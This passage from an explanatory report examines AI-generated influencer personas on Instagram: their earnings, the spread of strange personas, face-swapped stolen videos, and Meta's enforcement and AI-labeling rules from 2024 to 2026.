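| 692 stars at the largest package's rate | $10.74 | about $2,418 |

These totals don't subtract fees, so none of them is the operator's income. "At least" is also too strong, because some of the 225 may have joined for free, and the operator may have added accounts of their own to make the channel look busier. But the real total could be higher, since the estimate leaves out sales inside the channel and anyone who paid and later left. The estimate was also early, made when two posts on X mocking the account had just drawn more than 11 million views. By late March, AFP had found an Instagram page of conjoined twins, probably the same one, with 400,000 followers.

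Only about one follower in 1,150 had joined the channel. At the rate Dexter Thomas reported for Reels, 20 to 24 million views would earn as much as all the members' entry fees combined. The twins may well have had that many views, since many of their Reels drew millions each, but it isn't known whether Instagram paid the account anything.

### Why the personas keep getting stranger

404 Media calls this succession of gimmicks the "AI babe meta". In gaming, the "meta" is whichever tactic currently works best. Maiberg compared the Instagram version to the one on Twitch, where streamers watch what gets other streamers attention. Besides the twins, he described an account with more than 844,000 followers whose persona had three breasts, and others whose personas had dwarfism, vitiligo or amputated limbs.

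He gives three reasons for this. So many people were running AI influencers that an ordinary one no longer stood out, and operators moved from tame specialties such as redheads to stranger ones. Social media also tends to reward shocking or unusual posts with more engagement. Finally, because a generator can produce any picture that someone can describe, curiosity and sex drive will push pornography toward things nobody has seen before, an argument Cole had made when the site launched.

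The cases support the last part best, at least as an account of what operators can now do. A face swap needs footage of a real body, and an operator would struggle to find any of conjoined twins in bikinis, but an image generator can make such a picture from a prompt. The Maduro Reel shows how quickly someone can turn the news into a new picture. Higgsfield, a platform for making virtual models, offers albinism, vitiligo, scars and burns as options, and AFP quoted a promotional video for the platform that said AI influencers with vitiligo "have been really popular lately".

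There is good evidence that strange personas can attract enormous attention, but not that they usually attract more than ordinary ones. Reporters notice the accounts that succeed, and there may be hundreds of equally odd personas with few followers. Some of the twins' audience probably also came from X, where people were laughing at them. Instagram's recommendations clearly play some part, since Maiberg, like the tipster in 2024, engaged with these Reels and was then shown many more. But the same would presumably happen to someone who watched Reels of more ordinary personas, such as redheads.

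A crowded market is also plausible, since 404 Media had reviewed about a thousand accounts by November 2024. But the neat progression from red-haired to two-headed personas partly reflects the order in which the reporters found them. Accounts with amputee personas already existed in March 2025, and fake Down syndrome videos were still circulating in June 2026, long after creators had supposedly moved on. The celebrity Reels pair a famous man with a conventionally attractive persona rather than a strange one.

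The three-part account probably understates the role of imitation. Dozens of Reels have the same captions, cuts and audio, so their makers seem more likely to be copying a format that had worked for someone else than to be searching separately for a gap in the market. They have plenty of places to learn it. Koebler said on the podcast that Instagram was now showing him a lot of get-rich-quick material about making AI influencers, and many videos in which an AI-generated woman morphs into the man who made her.

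Stranger personas don't necessarily make more money. The twins attracted a huge audience but few customers, perhaps because many people came only to stare. A fair test would have the same operator sell the same product through different personas. The craft sellers came close to running one. Jeremy Carrasco of the research firm Riddance told AFP that the accounts using characters with Down syndrome had also tried to sell identical products with elderly characters, but only the operators know which sold more.

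## Meta's enforcement, 2024 to 2026

When Koebler asked Meta about face-swapped Reels in April 2024, it deleted the accounts he sent but did not comment or say which rule they had broken. Instead, it sent 404 Media a link to a blog post about its plans to move away from deletion. Meta would start labeling AI-generated content in May and, from July, stop removing videos solely because they broke its manipulated-video policy.

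Indicator, a publication that Alexios Mantzarlis founded with the journalist Craig Silverman, got mixed results from Meta in 2026. The site's newsletter, *Briefing* (2026), reported that after Indicator's story on fake celebrity photos, Meta removed the accounts that had posted them but left up many other AI influencers that hadn't labeled themselves. Silverman then sent Meta ten more accounts with celebrity photos and nearly 3 million followers combined. A spokesperson promised to review them, but nine were still online when the newsletter came out on March 13. Silverman had found all ten in roughly the previous two weeks, and Meta may have acted later.

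Meta later removed 21 of the 23 accounts whose personas wore a betting site's logo. It told Indicator that the accounts had violated its Authentic Identity Representation policy, which bans "identity misrepresentation to mislead or deceive others". It also cited its branded content rules, which require both a gambling company and the people promoting it to have written permission. The other two accounts kept posting the logo.

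Most undisclosed AI influencers seem to break the identity policy, because their operators present an invented woman as a real one. Yet Meta left many of them online after the celebrity story. Perhaps it acts more readily when it has a second reason to, such as the use of a famous man's face or an unauthorized gambling promotion.

Creators' own complaints were less effective than reporters' inquiries. Carolina Samani reported the "Julia Rossi" account several times, but it stayed up for many months and disappeared only while Fortune (2024) was investigating it. Riya Ulan, a model based in Malaysia, repeatedly reported an account that had put an AI-generated face with unnaturally dark skin over hers in three videos. One of the copies reached 173 million views on Instagram. TikTok banned the account after the BBC asked about it, but it was still active on Instagram when the BBC published its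 story.

That story, which also ran in The Namibian as *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*, came out in March 2026. The BBC and the AI publication Riddance had identified 60 accounts, mainly on Instagram, that used sexualized AI-generated Black women to lead viewers to paid explicit content. TikTok banned 20 accounts within days. Meta said only that it was investigating, though nine of the Instagram accounts the BBC was tracking seem to have disappeared. It isn't clear whether Meta or the accounts' operators removed them. About a third of the accounts in the wider investigation had a version on TikTok, so the 20 bans may have covered most of the TikTok accounts. The nine that disappeared from Instagram equal about 15% of the 60 identified.

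These cases probably make complaints seem to fail more often than they do, since creators whose complaints succeed have little reason to call a journalist. But in Samani's case, the only thing that changed when Fortune took an interest was who was asking about the account.

### Labels and lost reach

Meta's AI labels grew out of a dispute about a political video. In 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden with his granddaughter, edited to suggest inappropriate behavior. Meta left it up. Its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board also recommended labeling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

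Instagram began using a "Made with AI" label in May 2024. The label appeared when the person posting disclosed using AI, or when the file carried a signal that some AI tools leave. Some Photoshop tools triggered it even when 99% of a photograph was untouched by AI, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that summer.

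Until December 2026, people who posted realistic video or audio that they had created or altered digitally might have to label it, but images were exempt, according to Meta's help page. Also according to the page, Instagram put a label on the post if the file carried a signal that AI had created it, but if the signal showed only that AI had modified it, viewers had to open a menu to find out. A face-swapped Reel is a modified video, so even when the software left a signal, most viewers would probably have seen no label unless the operator had added one.

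One of 404 Media's criticisms also looks too strong under the old rule. In its article about the conjoined twins, whose account didn't mention AI, 404 Media wrote that Instagram's policy required another account with a three-breasted persona to disclose AI in its bio. The labeling requirement on Meta's help page covers individual videos and audio, and Instagram didn't require a label on profiles until months later. The account may still have broken the rule if its Reels had no labels.

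Instagram displayed Meta's AI labels more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024. Users clicked on or otherwise interacted with them about 60 million times, or roughly once in every 17,000 displays. People can read a label without clicking on it, but the low rate suggests that few wanted to know more. These figures don't measure how much AI content had no label.

Before the summer of 2026, Indicator tested whether platforms label AI-generated posts. Over three weeks, it published 516 of them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%, so Instagram's was lower. Meta regularly failed to label content made with its own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labeling would improve over time. LinkedIn and Google, which owns YouTube, didn't respond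 to Indicator's questions.

In May 2026, Instagram added an "AI creator" label for whole accounts. MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reported that the label was optional and wouldn't affect how Instagram recommended a creator's posts. An operator who was passing off a persona as a real woman had no reason to add it.

On August 31, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and announced a penalty for accounts that should have it but don't. The old name could also have described a human who uses AI tools. Instagram explained on its creator blog that "people don’t like seeing a profile that seems human" and later learning that the person is AI-generated (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*). The new label is for accounts whose featured person "was generated or substantially created with AI" (Instagram, quoted by Net Influencer).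 Instagram would probably count a face-swapped persona, because the new face makes her a different person, though an operator could argue that she is mostly a real woman's body.

Two days later, TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) reported that creators could already apply the label and that Instagram would start finding and notifying unlabeled profiles over the following weeks. Regulatory pressure may have contributed to the change. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* mentioned it as one motive, and Indicator had expected labeling laws in California and the European Union to take effect that summer.

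On December 2, Instagram extended the penalty to individual posts. The new rule ended the exemption for realistic images and took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Cartoons and minor edits remain exempt. Sunnetci (2026) reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that Instagram had also begun to warn people before they publish a file with signs of AI.

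| Rule | Who must act | Penalty | How to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI info" on posts, from 2024 | People posting realistic video or audio that they made or altered digitally | Unspecified; Meta warned that there "may be penalties" | Meta's help page describes no appeal |
| "AI creator" on profiles, May 2026 | Nobody, because the label was optional | None | Not needed |
| "AI-generated profile", August 31, 2026 | Accounts that feature an AI-generated person | Instagram stops recommending the profile | Add the label to regain reach, or appeal if Instagram is wrong |
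| Realistic AI posts, December 2, 2026 | People posting realistic AI-generated images, video or audio | Instagram stops recommending the post, and the whole account after repeated violations | Add the label to regain reach, or request a review |

Losing recommendations is a serious penalty for an AI influencer, because operators rely on recommended Reels to find new subscribers. It does much less harm to an account that already has a large audience. Its followers can still see its posts and click the link to Fanvue, so the operator can keep selling to them.

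### Labeled but still stolen

Neither the August rule nor the December one depends on who filmed the original video. If the Adrianna Avellino account were still running, its operator could label the profile and every Reel, keep using videos of Ella Cervetto's body, and lose no reach under either rule. Most of the face-swapping accounts that 404 Media counted in 2024 already mentioned AI in their bios and would only have had to add Instagram's own label. The 40 that didn't would have had more to lose by disclosing, but they too could have complied without removing any stolen clips.

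A creator who wants a copy removed therefore has to rely on other rules, such as those on impersonation or copyright. In October 2026, WIRED reported that impersonation complaints had failed for comedians whose jokes were used in videos of AI-generated women. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026), a summary of that report, describes how the comedian Julia Jasunas found one of her jokes on the account of "Aylen Skye", which had 250,000 followers. The video copied the joke word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs", and advertised a website that redirected to adult content on Fanvue.

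Jasunas reported the video for impersonation. She said Meta told her the video broke no rule because Skye wasn't pretending to be her and was passing the joke off as its own. A face swap could weaken an impersonation complaint in the same way, because the operator removes the face that would identify the creator and presents the body under a new name.

Another comedian, George Brett Olson, posted a comparison of his routine with a near-identical one by "Tiffany Sloane", an account with more than 375,000 followers. His followers reported Sloane's video and told him that Meta had found no violation. Sloane's operator replied "sorry, won't happen again", then deleted the video and many other Reels.

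Jokes, though, have historically had little copyright protection, partly because comedians have long used similar setups and punch lines. A creator who filmed her own video has a much clearer claim to it, and Paige Davis eventually got a face-swapped copy of hers taken down by filing a formal intellectual property complaint. Meta's reply to Jasunas is therefore good evidence of how narrowly it defines impersonation, but not of how it handles copyright claims over stolen footage.

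Olson also tagged Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who replied that he didn't think it was "practical for us to try and ban AI content". He added that Instagram wanted to send more traffic to original creators, and that it would be good to work out what to do about AI accounts that copy wholesale. Instagram had already changed its recommendations to discourage accounts from reposting other people's work. But MediaPost noted that Meta's definition of original content doesn't exclude AI-generated personas, so it's unclear whether a stolen Reel with a new face counts as a repost.

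TikTok's rules address copying more directly. In June 2026, Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* summarized a Glamour UK investigation into AI personas modeled on Black women. Operators often built these personas from real women's content. Josephine, a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone, found an AI-generated woman repeating every move of a dance she had posted nearly four years earlier. The copy drew far more views than her original. Cybersecurity expert Sarah Armstrong-Smith told Glamour that such personas resemble real people but look artificial enough "to try to bypass any potential claims" of identity theft or copyright infringement.

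TikTok said it had removed several accounts and cited its ban on AI content that uses private individuals' material without their consent. Under that rule, Josephine's complaint would be valid whether or not the persona was labeled. Meta said it had removed accounts that violated its policies, but it did not say how many accounts or which policies. It is therefore unclear whether Meta acted because the operators had copied Black women's videos or because the accounts promoted sexual content.

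### Unable or unwilling

In November 2024, 404 Media wrote that Instagram was "unable or unwilling" to stop the flood of AI content and protect human creators. 404 Media made nearly the same charge against Meta in its January 2026 article on fake celebrity affairs.

Part of Meta's answer is that it allows AI personas that disclose they are AI, so it isn't trying to remove all of them. Fanvue allows them too, and someone who knowingly follows a virtual model isn't being deceived. One can object to the policy because labeled AI influencers still compete with creators such as Elaina St James, but accounts that follow Meta's rules aren't evidence that Meta can't enforce them.

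Detection is also difficult. Meta acknowledges that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's concession about the December rule that "our systems may not always get this right". Photographers whose pictures Instagram mislabeled in 2024 got a misleading caption, but a real model whom Instagram now mistakes for an AI influencer could lose the views that bring her subscribers, at least until someone reviews her case. This risk is a good reason to notify people, let them appeal and use a reversible penalty. Meta is probably also right not to reduce the reach of labeled accounts, because doing so would give operators another reason to hide.

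Technical difficulty only partly explains Meta's enforcement failures. Indicator's audit found that Meta often failed to label content from its own image generators, which should be the easiest for it to recognize. When reporters send Meta a list of accounts, they have also done most of the detection for it. The adult sites behind the 60 accounts in the BBC's investigation labeled the images as AI-generated, so a moderator could have confirmed the use of AI by following the links. Meta's failure to act on accounts like these seems to reflect its priorities more than its ability.

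The charge that Meta is unwilling to act is strongest on stolen videos. None of the four labeling changes gives creators a new way to get a copied video removed, more than two years after Koebler sent Meta the first examples. 404 Media's criticism on undisclosed personas is weaker than it was in 2024, because Meta has taken substantial action on them since August.

There is little evidence on whether operators have complied since September. By mid-October, about six weeks after the profile rule was announced, most of Aylen Skye's posts had AI labels but the profile itself did not. WIRED found that some of the other accounts copying comedians had labels, while others had none or used them inconsistently, and that all the accounts it flagged were still online. Meta may still have enforced the rule, because the penalty is a loss of recommendations, not deletion, and outsiders can't easily see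 whether Instagram has applied it. Tiffany Sloane's account, which started in August, found a large audience, but Instagram was free to recommend it if it had the right label.

These are also only a handful of accounts, which WIRED learned of because comedians had noticed the theft. There are no good public figures for how many profiles have added the label, how many have lost recommendations, or how often appeals succeed. The December rule is too new to judge. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubted that Meta would enforce it effectively, pointing to realistic AI videos of child abuse that her publication, Futurism, had found Meta failing to remove. She also cited Meta employees who had told The Guardian that the company's move toward automated moderation was a "mess", which Meta disputed.
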